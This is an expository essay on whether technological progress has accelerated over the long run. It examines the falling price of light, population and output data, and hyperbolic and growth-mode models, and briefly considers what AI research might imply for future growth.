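# Has technological progress sped up over the long run? The evidence from prices, output and growth models, and what it implies for AI in research

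## What would it mean for technological progress to speed up?

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce from given amounts of labour, equipment and land. Different measures give different answers about whether that growth has become faster over the centuries. The economist William Nordhaus traced the price of artificial light back to prehistory and found that it fell faster in each successive era. Yet *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2015) shows that output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 2% or so a year since 1870. These findings can both be true because the first concerns the price of a single good and the second concerns output across the whole economy.

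### Levels and growth rates

The level of a technology is how much it can do at a given date. Its growth rate is the percentage change in that level over a year. Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, so a technology can improve for centuries without accelerating.

According to Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, American corn yields rose from roughly 100 bushels per acre in 1980 to about 150 in 2008. They gained a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year, so their growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% as yields rose. To keep growing at 1.5%, yields would have had to gain 2.25 bushels a year by the end of the period.

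Progress in corn looks steady when measured in bushels but slowing when measured in percentages. Clancy reports that economists argue over which description is right. The convention of using percentages comes from growth theory. In its standard models, income per person can grow at a constant percentage rate only if technology does too. Percentages are also useful because they have no units, so we can compare progress in corn with progress in lighting or computing.

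### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the level, so when a quantity doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) uses this contrast to describe the history of human population.

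Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, then take 199.8 years, and the total never reaches 200 years however many doublings follow. The level at time *t* is *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The growth rate is 1/(*T* − *t*), which equals the level divided by *C*.

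The table compares this path with an exponential one and one with equal yearly gains. All three start at 100 and reach 200 after a century. Brackets show the growth rate at each date.

| Year | Equal gains of 1 a year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (1.0%) | 100 (0.7%) | 100 (0.5%) |
| 100 | 200 (0.5%) | 200 (0.7%) | 200 (1.0%) |
| 150 | 250 (0.4%) | 283 (0.7%) | 400 (2.0%) |
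| 175 | 275 (0.36%) | 336 (0.7%) | 800 (4.0%) |

No real quantity becomes infinite, and researchers who fit hyperbolas to history do not expect one to. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* estimates a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy, and interprets it as a sign of a transition to a new kind of behaviour. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the smooth formula goes to infinity at a finite date, but a version of the same model that advances in discrete steps does not.

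Hyperbolic growth is also easy to misread. In the table, the growth rate rises from 0.5% to 4% while the underlying rule stays the same. Someone who saw only the last 25 years might look for a revolution to explain the fast growth.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart on an ordinary chart, because both curves stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply. Economists therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal heights represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. The slope of the line is then the growth rate. Exponential growth gives a straight line, equal yearly gains give a line that flattens, and acceleration gives a line that steepens. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) plots population and output per person in the West (the United States and twelve western European countries) over 2,000 years on this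 scale, and both lines steepen. On the same kind of scale, output per person in the United States since 1870 follows a nearly straight line.

### Output and productivity for a whole economy

Unlike corn, the combined output of an economy that makes corn, haircuts and software has no natural unit, so statisticians average the growth rates of the different goods, weighting each by its share of spending. This average is the growth rate of real output, or of real GDP (gross domestic product) for a whole country. In an example from Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, a good that takes 20% of spending adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth if its quantity rises by 1%.

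The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) shows how much weights affect measured growth with a worked example in *Estimating Methods* (2023), part of its handbook. People buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10, so apples take 40% of spending and oranges 60%. A year later they buy 20 of each, so apple purchases have doubled and orange purchases have fallen by a third. Weighted by the first year's spending shares, total purchases have grown by 20% (40 minus 20). But the price of oranges has doubled, and at the second year's prices the growth is only 6%. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives 12.7%.

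Shares of spending change over decades. Trammell imagines an economy that at first makes only food, in quantities that grow 5% a year, and then invents string quartets, which grow 1% a year. Output grows 4.6% a year when quartets take a tenth of spending, and 1.4% when they take nine tenths. As food becomes abundant, people value extra food less, so spending moves to quartets and measured growth falls towards 1%, even though nobody has less food and the technology of growing it improves as fast as before.

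Output can also rise because people work more hours or firms install more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for this by measuring output per unit of combined labour and capital, and economists use it as their usual stand-in for the level of technology. According to *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025. Capital grew 2.7% and labour 1.1%, for a weighted average of 1.7%. TFP grew 0.8%, which differs slightly from the gap between output and input growth because the figures are rounded.

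The residual, TFP, includes more than technological change. BLS also lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses. Jones recalls an old name for the residual, the "measure of our ignorance", and writes it as the product of two terms, the stock of knowledge and everything else that affects productivity. The second term can change a good deal. Clancy cites work that traces part of the decline in American TFP growth since 2000 to consumers' growing spending on services and workers moving house less often, rather than to a failure of invention.

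### Three kinds of evidence

The price of a fixed service is the most direct evidence of progress in a single technology. For light, the usual unit is 1,000 lumen-hours, which is what a 1,000-lumen lamp gives in an hour, priced in money or in hours of work. Because buyers want light rather than candles, a single series can run from tallow candles to electric bulbs. A price index for candles would miss the bulb. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, likewise requires computer prices to refer to constant quality so that they register better machines. Such evidence is limited because it covers only one technology. Light may have improved much faster than shoes or surgery, and its price alone doesn't show how much it matters in people's budgets. A price in hours of work also falls when wages rise, even if lamps haven't improved.

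Output and TFP cover everything people buy and sell, so they are the natural test of overall progress. But they are also subject to the weighting problem. If an economy keeps inventing valuable but slow-growing goods, its measured growth can stay flat or fall even while each of its older technologies improves rapidly.

For periods before modern national accounts, population growth has to stand in for technological progress. The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus. With a fixed amount of land, each extra person lowers output per head, and people cannot survive if it falls below subsistence level. Population therefore settles at the size that the technology of the day can feed, so population growth tracks technological progress. Jones and Romer cite estimates that world population grew from 3.3 million in 25,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, or 0.016% a year. No price or output series gives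 comparable coverage of that period.

But this inference holds only if land was scarce. Jones, who has used that assumption in his own models, admits that until very recently people who needed more land may have simply spread out and found it. In that case, population could have grown without better technology. The method also stops working in modern times. Once families no longer have more children as they grow richer, better technology raises incomes rather than population, so population no longer measures technology.

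### Three hypotheses

Continuous acceleration is the view that growth has sped up throughout history as the economy and its stock of ideas grew. Jones and Romer count accelerating growth over thousands of years among the basic facts that any theory has to explain. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) presents a much stronger version. It fits one hyperbola to world output and finds no take-off at the Industrial Revolution or any other time. That curve would have reached infinity in 1972, but the paper also finds that the world economy moved onto a slower path from about 1955, so even the strong version holds only until the mid-twentieth century.

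A rival hypothesis is that growth shifted only once, from near-stagnation to a steady rate. On Jones's figures, output per person in the West only about doubled between AD 1 and 1820, then rose more than twentyfold in the next two centuries. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, the engineer John Lienhard (1979) studied how the rate of improvement in technologies themselves had changed over time. On a logarithmic chart, a single shift appears as two straight lines with a bend between them, while continuous acceleration appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper. The two are hard to tell apart with only a handful of uncertain observations before 1800, but they differ after the bend, where only continuous acceleration requires the growth rate to keep rising.

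Philippon (2022) takes an intermediate position in *Additive Growth*, arguing that TFP rises by equal yearly amounts and that the size of the yearly increase has jumped only a few times, in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930.

The slowdown hypothesis holds that technology advanced significantly more slowly between the 1970s and the 2020s than in the fifty years before. As in the corn problem, the answer depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or in absolute gains. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) sets American TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That is growth of 2.5% a year at the start, 1.25% after forty years, when TFP has doubled, and about 1% after sixty. The percentage growth rate has therefore fallen sharply even though the yearly gain has not shrunk. A contributor to *Discussion on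 Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online exchange about Philippon's earlier paper, objects that exponentials fit longer stretches of history better, and that the straight line's success on recent data has more to do with how the models treat random error.

Short records cannot settle such disputes. Jones and colleagues estimate that if growth starts at 2% a year and random noise has a standard deviation of 1%, it takes about ten years for the straight-line and exponential forecasts to lie two standard deviations apart. Anyone watching the productivity statistics for a change of trend faces a similar wait.

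More than one of the hypotheses can be right, since they cover different periods. Growth could have accelerated for millennia, held steady for a century and then slowed.

### Why the answer matters for AI

Forecasts about AI depend on whether the causes of past acceleration could return. In Jones and Romer's model, people produce ideas, and ideas allow the land to feed more people. Left unchecked, this loop would make both population and ideas infinite in finite time, but it broke because fertility could not keep up. An earlier simulation by Jones, in *Growth Over the Very Long Run*, gives even more weight to institutions, above all to the rising share of output that went to inventors. If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers would no longer depend on births, and the loop might restart. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links,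 the parts of production that improve slowly, would moderate the resulting explosion in growth. Trammell thinks explosive growth is a real possibility, but warns that new and slower-growing goods could keep it from showing up in GDP even as machines transformed what people can make.

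## What does the price of light show?

A lumen from a wood fire is the same physical quantity as a lumen from an electric bulb, which makes light a good test of long-run technological progress. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1994, published as a book chapter in 1996) estimated the price of light from prehistory to 1992 and found that it fell faster in each era than in the one before. A British series from Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, has a similar break around 1800, but the fall slowed after 1950.

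### How Nordhaus measured the price

Nordhaus worked out how much light each device gives per unit of fuel and found the price of the fuel. Dividing the fuel price by the light gives the price of 1,000 lumen-hours, and dividing that by the hourly wage gives the hours of work needed to buy that light.

Nordhaus measured the light from the oldest devices himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood over three hours and recorded the firelight with a Minolta light meter. He then bought a Roman oil lamp and added a wick and sesame oil. An eggcupful of oil burned all day, more brightly than the fire. The radio reporters Kestenbaum and Goldstein add that he set up the lamp in his dining room and wrote down the readings by hand.

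The table gives some of his results, as reported by Human Progress, a website about long-run trends in living standards. Lumens per watt measure how efficiently a device turns energy into light. Town gas was a fuel made from coal, and spermaceti is a wax from sperm whales.

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.002 |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale oil | 0.13 |
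| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68.3 |

Tallow candles, made from animal fat, show how to convert the price of light into hours of work. On Nordhaus's estimate, as the BBC reports it, 60 hours of work bought enough candles to burn one for two hours and twenty minutes every evening for a year, or about 850 hours. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so that comes to about 11,000 lumen-hours. Buying 1,000 lumen-hours therefore took about 5.4 hours of work, which is Nordhaus's figure for 1800.

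The figure for wood fires is much rougher. Nordhaus estimated that producing 1,000 lumen-hours took about 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood. He attributed all of this labour to light, although the same fire also cooked food and kept people warm. On the other hand, counting lumens ignores improvements in comfort and safety. A lumen from a flickering fire or a smelly tallow candle counts as much as one from a clean electric bulb.

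### The rate of fall in each era

Jones and Romer calculated growth rates from Nordhaus's money prices, after adjusting for inflation. Between 38,000 BC and 1750 BC the price of light fell by only about 17%, or 0.0005% a year. From then until the early 1800s it fell by 0.06% a year, which cut it to about an eighth over 3,500 years. It fell by 2.3% a year in the nineteenth century, fast enough to halve every 30 years, and by 6.3% a year in the twentieth, fast enough to halve every 11.

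The efficiency of the devices followed a similar pattern. In a passage quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), Nordhaus estimates that efficiency rose by 0.01% a year between Paleolithic and Babylonian lamps, by 0.04% a year from then until the candles of the early nineteenth century, and by 3.5% a year between 1800 and 1992.

According to Nordhaus's figures, as reported by Human Progress, buying 1,000 lumen-hours of light took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, less than half a second, in 1992. Measured in hours of work, the price in 1900 was 0.22/5.4, or 0.041, of the price in 1800. The hundredth root of 0.041 is 0.969, so the price fell by an average of 3.1% a year. The same calculation for 1900 to 1992 gives a fall of 7.8% a year.

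These rates are higher than Jones and Romer's because wages rose, which lowers the price of light in hours of work but not in money. The gaps between the two sets of rates, 0.8 percentage points in the nineteenth century and 1.5 in the twentieth, roughly equal wage growth after inflation.

A money price adjusted for inflation compares light with the other things people buy, so it shows how much faster lighting improved than the average good. A price in hours of work also includes the general progress that raised wages. Neither measure is the only right one, but the acceleration appears in both, and only a small part of it comes from faster wage growth.

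### Light in Britain since 1300

Nordhaus's series moves from one device to the next. Fouquet and Pearson instead estimated the average price of the lighting that people in Britain used. They took candle prices from the records of institutions such as Eton College, Greenwich Hospital and the Navy, and later prices from gas companies and government statistics. They divided each fuel's price by the efficiency of the lamps that burned it, then weighted each source by how much people spent on it (Fouquet and Pearson 2012, *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*).

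These weights matter because new kinds of lighting spread slowly. Gas took from the 1810s until about 1850 to replace candles as the main source of light, and the cost of installing pipes kept many households from using it until the 1890s. Electric bulbs went on sale in the 1880s, but gas lamps improved in response, and electric light became cheaper than gaslight only in the 1920s.

The next table shows annual rates calculated from the prices, in 2000 pounds, in the 2005 and 2012 papers. The last column, from the 2005 paper, shows how quickly average lighting efficiency rose.

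| Period | Fall in price a year (2005 paper) | Fall in price a year (2012 paper) | Rise in efficiency a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–1750 | 0.1% | 0.1% (from 1711) | 0.1% |
| 1750–1800 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1850 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1850–1900 | 2.9% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 1900–1950 | 6.4% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

In both papers, the price of light hardly changed before 1750, fell fastest between 1900 and 1950, and then fell more slowly. The papers use different price indexes to adjust for inflation, and they differ on whether the price fell faster in the first or second half of the nineteenth century. In the 2005 figures, the price fell by an average of 0.2% a year between 1300 and 1800 and about 4% a year between 1800 and 2000.

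The low average before 1800 hides some large swings. The price of light fell by 44% between 1300 and 1500 and then rose by 23% by 1750, largely because the price of animal fat fell and then rose. A tax on candles in the early eighteenth century added about 10% to the price. Fouquet and Pearson warn that the early records often come from a few institutions in the south of England, and that some figures are interpolations. They advise readers to look at broad trends and orders of magnitude.

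*A historical perspective on energy innovation* (Fouquet, 2026) provides newer data that run to 2023. Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* reports that, in these data, a million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the early fourteenth century, between £10,000 and £15,000 in the eighteenth, and £2.15 in 2023. These figures imply that the price fell by 0.2% to 0.3% a year before the Industrial Revolution. If the price was still about £10,000 in 1800, it fell by an average of 3.7% a year from then until 2023.

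The medieval price in Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) is about 70% higher than in the 2005 paper. The new data are adjusted for inflation with a Bank of England index, and the choice of index can matter a great deal over seven centuries. But a 70% difference spread over 500 years changes the annual rate of change by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is far too little to explain the contrast between the centuries before and after 1800.

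### LEDs and the price since 2000

The British price of light has changed little since 2000, even though the European Union banned the sale of ordinary incandescent bulbs from September 2012, leaving buyers with halogen bulbs, compact fluorescents and light-emitting diodes (LEDs). The 2012 paper gives a price of £2.50 for 2000. The 2023 price of £2.15 is only 14% lower, a fall of 0.7% a year. The 2005 paper gives £1.70 for 2000, which would mean the price had risen. The three sets of figures are not fully comparable, so even the direction of change is uncertain, but none of them suggests a fall like that of the early twentieth century.

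This is weak evidence about LEDs themselves. The price of light depends on the price of electricity as well as on the lamp, so a rise in electricity prices can cancel out the gain from a more efficient bulb. The series also leaves out the cost of lamps, so it doesn't count the many replacement bulbs that an LED lasting tens of thousands of hours saves its owner. Fouquet explains in *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions* that dividing the price of energy by the efficiency of the appliance ignores the appliance's depreciation. In the 2012 paper, Fouquet and Pearson report that they could not find enough data on lamp prices to include them.

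### How much depends on the last lamp

Nordhaus's twentieth-century rate depends heavily on the compact fluorescent lamp, which comes at the end of the period he measured. The BBC gives his results as the amount of light that 60 hours of work would buy. In 1900, that much work bought ten days of continuous light from a bulb about 100 times as bright as a candle. By 1920 it bought more than five months, and by 1990 ten years. A couple of years later, with compact fluorescents, it bought 52 years.

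Measured in hours of work, the price of light fell by about 13% a year from 1900 to 1920 and by 4.4% a year from 1920 to 1990. After that it dropped to a fifth of its 1990 level in about two years. If the series ended in 1990, the average fall since 1900 would be 6.3% a year in hours of work instead of 7.8%. Measured in money, it would be a little under 5% a year instead of Jones and Romer's 6.3%.

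Leaving out the fluorescent lamp narrows the gap between the two centuries, but the price of light still fell about twice as fast in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth, when it fell 2.3% a year. The twentieth-century rate without the lamp is also close to the British rate, which works out at 4.5% or 5% a year between 1900 and 2000, depending on the paper.

The twentieth century fits continuous acceleration less well. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the gain between 1900 and 1990 came in the first twenty years. If wages grew at their average rate for the century, the money price of light fell by roughly 3% a year between 1920 and 1990, not much faster than in the nineteenth century.

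Including the fluorescent lamp in 1992 makes sense if the series measures what engineers could make, but it is too early if the series measures what people paid for light, because few households had switched. Twenty years later, Fouquet and Pearson wrote that compact fluorescents had only begun to affect average prices in Britain, because consumers had adopted them more slowly than expected. The same improvement can appear in a single year in a series based on the best device, but over decades in one based on actual use.

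### Better lamps and cheaper energy

Light can also become cheaper because fuel does. In the 2005 figures for Britain, the price of energy for lighting fell about sixfold between 1800 and 2000, from 25p to 4p per kilowatt-hour. Over the same period, the light produced per kilowatt-hour rose 700-fold, from 36 lumen-hours to 25,000. Because the two gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where cheaper energy accounts for about a fifth of the fall in the price of light and better lamps for the rest. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports similar proportions for the whole period from 1300 to 2000, with energy 10 times cheaper and lighting nearly 1,400 times more efficient.

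The contributions of cheaper energy and more efficient lighting changed over time. Between 1750 and 1800, most of the fall in the price of light came from cheaper tallow, so better candles explain little of the first sign of faster progress in the price series. Between 1900 and 1950, the average price of energy for lighting rose because people were switching from gas to more expensive electricity, but light still became much cheaper because efficiency improved 23-fold. Between 1950 and 2000, energy prices fell by three fifths and efficiency slightly more than doubled, so cheaper energy contributed more than half of the fall in the price of light.

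The late slowdown happened because ordinary bulbs had nearly stopped improving. Visualizing Energy reports that the efficiency of electric lamps rose fivefold between 1879 and 1913. Nordhaus's figures show about the same gain, from 2.6 to 14.2 lumens per watt, but it took from 1883 to 1990. The two sources may not measure the same lamps, but together they suggest that most of the progress came early. Fouquet and Pearson also find that the incandescent bulb changed little after the 1930s.

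Cheaper energy often results from technological progress too. Better methods of generating electricity, for example, cut its price sharply in the early twentieth century. But that progress was in power stations, and it lowered the cost of running every electrical device. The efficiency column better shows whether lighting technology itself has accelerated, and the slowdown after 1950 is even clearer there than in the price.

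### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Lighting became more efficient because each kind of lamp improved and because people switched to better kinds. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* gives British figures that separate these effects. Candles improved from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour between 1700 and 1900, or 0.5% a year. Gas lamps improved from 68 to 880 between 1800 and 1950, or 1.7% a year. Nordhaus's figures for filament bulbs imply an improvement of 1.6% a year between 1883 and 1990.

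All of these rates are well below the average for all lighting, which was 3.3% a year between 1800 and 2000. The average is higher because people also switched to more efficient kinds of lighting. Gas lamps were at first about twice as efficient as tallow candles, electric lamps were about ten times as efficient as the gas lamps they replaced, and compact fluorescents were about five times as efficient as filament bulbs.

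A single switch to a better kind of lamp can greatly raise the average growth in efficiency over 50 years. A tenfold gain, for example, adds 4.7% a year. Britain moved from gas to electricity mostly between 1900 and 1950, when efficiency rose by 6.5% a year. Taking out a tenfold gain for that move leaves about 1.7% a year, the same rate at which gas lamps had been improving. The arithmetic is rough, because some people in 1900 still used candles or kerosene and a few already had electricity. Still, it suggests that the fast growth of those decades came mainly from the move to electricity, and that progress within each kind of lamp was no faster than before.

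If progress in lighting were accelerating continuously, each switch to a new technology should bring a larger gain or come sooner after the last. The record since 1800 shows little sign of either. Electricity brought a larger gain than gas, but compact fluorescents brought a smaller gain than electricity. Gas became the main source of light by about 1850 and electricity around the 1930s, and compact fluorescents began to spread in the 1990s. With so few switches, any trend in their size or timing would be hard to detect.

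The evidence for a break around 1800 is much stronger. Nordhaus told Kestenbaum and Goldstein that improvements between Babylonian times and about 1800 were "very modest", and that the pace then changed enormously. He estimated that a day's work bought about ten minutes of light for a room in Babylon, five hours with kerosene in the nineteenth century, and 20,000 hours in the 1990s. The hypothesis of a single shift explains most of the record for light since 1300, but progress also sped up for a time when electricity replaced gas.

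## Did output and population growth rise over the centuries?

Light is only one product, so the faster fall in its price could be peculiar to lighting. Population and output cover the whole economy, and both have grown far faster since 1800 than in any earlier period. Their growth rates may have risen continuously, as on a hyperbola, or in a few steps with steady growth in between, and world data from before about 1500 are too rough to show which. England has better records, which show almost no productivity growth before about 1600, slow growth for the next two centuries, and faster growth after that.

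### More people, more inventors

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) used world population from one million BC to 1990 as a measure of technology, on the Malthusian assumption that technology limits population. Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas. Everyone can use all of these ideas, and an invention takes no more work to make for a million users than for ten. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, and so does population, which makes population growth hyperbolic.

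To test this, Kremer compared the population growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of the period. Growth was about 0.5 percentage points a year faster for each extra billion people, and near zero when the population was near zero, as the theory predicts. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population size, growth would have been about as fast in small populations as in large ones. Three other sets of population estimates gave increases of 0.5 to 0.8 points per billion people.

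Most of this close fit comes from recent centuries. The table, calculated from Kremer's population figures, checks the rule one period at a time. The last column shows the percentage points of growth per billion people for the hyperbola that connects the populations at the start and end of each period. If one hyperbola described all of history, this number would be the same in every row.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth a year | Points of growth per billion people |
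|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 1.0 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 4.5 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.4 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.3 |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% | 0.4 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 0.5 |

The rule fits the data from 1800 to 1990 very well. But between 5000 and 1000 BC, population grew about nine times as fast as the modern figure implies for its size, and in the first millennium AD it grew less than half as fast as implied. Growth in the first millennium AD was even slower than in the previous millennium, although the world began it with more than three times as many people as it had 1,000 years earlier. These errors hardly affect the regression, because growth was so slow that even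 a ninefold error amounts to a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Kremer has explanations for some of the cases that don't fit his theory. Early populations may have grown quickly because people were still settling empty land. Random shocks could have caused the later reversals. For example, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death left fewer people alive in 1400 than in 1200. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test on the period where it fits worst.

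The rule also broke down in the late twentieth century. According to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. If growth still rose by 0.5 percentage points per billion people, today's population of eight billion would be increasing by 4% a year. Kremer had expected a slowdown, because families have fewer children once they become rich enough. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve without allowing for this effect and concluded, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

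Kremer's data are therefore strong evidence that population growth rose enormously between prehistory and the 1960s, but much weaker evidence that it rose continuously.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions that were cut off from one another, so it doesn't rely on estimates of prehistoric population. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster.

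By 1500, technology was more advanced in the larger regions. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, with about 0.4 people per square kilometre, and Australia had hunter-gatherers, with 0.03. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order only 1 time in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

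Those odds hold only if nothing else about a large landmass helps its inhabitants. But a large landmass has more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. Kremer's formula also fits the sizes of the gaps less well than the ranking. To match the Old World's density, it needs 3.4 points of growth per billion people, almost seven times the estimate from world population. Even then, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure.

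The test moderately supports the idea that larger populations invent more, which is a reason to expect growth to accelerate. But it compares five regions at one date, so it cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly.

### Output per person

Once people live well above subsistence, output per person is the better measure. The most widely used estimates for the distant past come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives his figures for world output per person as $467 a year in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars. Output per person fell slightly over the first millennium and then grew by about 0.04% a year until 1500.

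Maddison's figures for the West show a similar pattern. Jones and Romer report a doubling between AD 1 and 1820, or 0.04% a year, and a twentyfold rise since then, or about 1.6% a year. The size of the change supports their case for acceleration, but a single shift in the nineteenth century would produce almost the same figures. The shift was not instantaneous, since Kremer puts growth in income per person at 0.5% a year at the start of that century and 2% at the end.

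Growth at the technological frontier is also hard to measure because the leading economy changes. Italy, China, the Netherlands and Britain have each been among the most productive places in the world at some point. A series for any one of them mixes advances in the best available technology with that country's own rise and decline. A frontier series would follow whichever country was ahead, but the early estimates are too sparse for that. Roodman uses France instead, because it was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has good data from 1280. Because the estimates cover so few early dates, one unusually good or bad century can also look like a trend.

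### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman's main model covers gross world product, the combined output of all countries, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Shocks to output have lasting effects. For example, a plague that delays one invention also delays the inventions that would have built on it. Earlier researchers had mostly left out these effects by fitting a smooth curve and treating each departure from it as a separate error.

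In Roodman's model, the growth rate at any moment is roughly

growth rate = *sY*<sup>*B*</sup> + *δ* + random shock,

where *Y* is output, *δ* allows for the decay of knowledge and equipment, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, output grows exponentially apart from the shocks. If *B* is one, the first term doubles whenever output doubles, as on a simple hyperbola. Any value above zero can send output to infinity at a finite date.

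Open Philanthropy published twenty alternative histories, produced by running the model from the world of 10,000 BC with different shocks. One reaches infinity by 3000 BC, while others have not done so by AD 5000.

Roodman chose the constants that make each recorded level of output as likely as possible given the one before, and gave the oldest observations about a third as much weight as modern ones. The preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by roughly 46% each time output doubles. Starting from actual output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047. Roodman sees this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal prediction.

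The projected date of the growth explosion depends little on the ancient figures. When Roodman cut the oldest ones by almost two thirds, and later ones by less, the median date moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising them by a similar factor moved it to 2043. Recent figures matter much more. When the data end in 2000 instead of 2019, the median date is 2031, sixteen years earlier.

World output grew much more slowly than the model implied. If we ignore the shocks and the small decay term, output on a path with *B* at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, averaging 3.7% growth a year.

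Roodman also refitted the model at successive dates, using only the data up to each date, and checked where the next observation fell among the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations that started from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, but every observation since 1990 was low. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in recent decades. If the model were right, high and low observations would be scattered at random, so the long runs of each suggest that the process itself changed.

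Output per person fits the model even worse. When Roodman applied the model to output per person for the world and for France, the median simulation reached infinity by 6600 BC. Most growth in total output before modern times was growth in population, so the model's good fit to total output largely repeats Kremer's finding about population and adds little evidence that living standards followed a hyperbola.

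Roodman's results are very strong evidence against a single exponential for the past 12,000 years. They support acceleration over that span as a whole, but they are also evidence against a single unchanging hyperbola, especially one that continued after 1960.

### A few growth modes

A series of exponentials, each faster than the last, can also look like a hyperbola over a long period. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits such a series to world output over the past two million years. In its preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and will double every 6.3 years once the transition to industry is complete. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, in which output becomes infinite in 2004.

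The comparison favours the growth modes because Hanson's curve has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has two or three, so the curve would be expected to fit better. It has also predicted later growth poorly. In Hanson's estimates, the industrial mode, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6% a year, became dominant in 2020. Actual growth did not rise towards that rate.

A simpler version adds the exponentials together and fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8%. Output doubles every 15 years in its industrial mode, which is closer to recent experience. But it needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to cover the gradual change from farming to industry. Hanson found no natural interpretation for this extra mode. The number of modes therefore depends partly on how the model handles transitions.

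Hanson also speculated that another mode could arrive within a century, with output doubling every few weeks. He extrapolated from two or three earlier transitions, which are far too few to give reliable odds. But the growth-mode view clearly describes the past better than the hyperbola in one respect, because it allows growth to stay constant for long periods, as it roughly did among the richest countries after 1870.

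Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made a similar criticism of the hyperbolic reading in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel argued that pre-modern data are too unreliable to show that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a real break with the past. If so, past acceleration gives much less reason to expect more of it, because whatever caused the break need not happen again.

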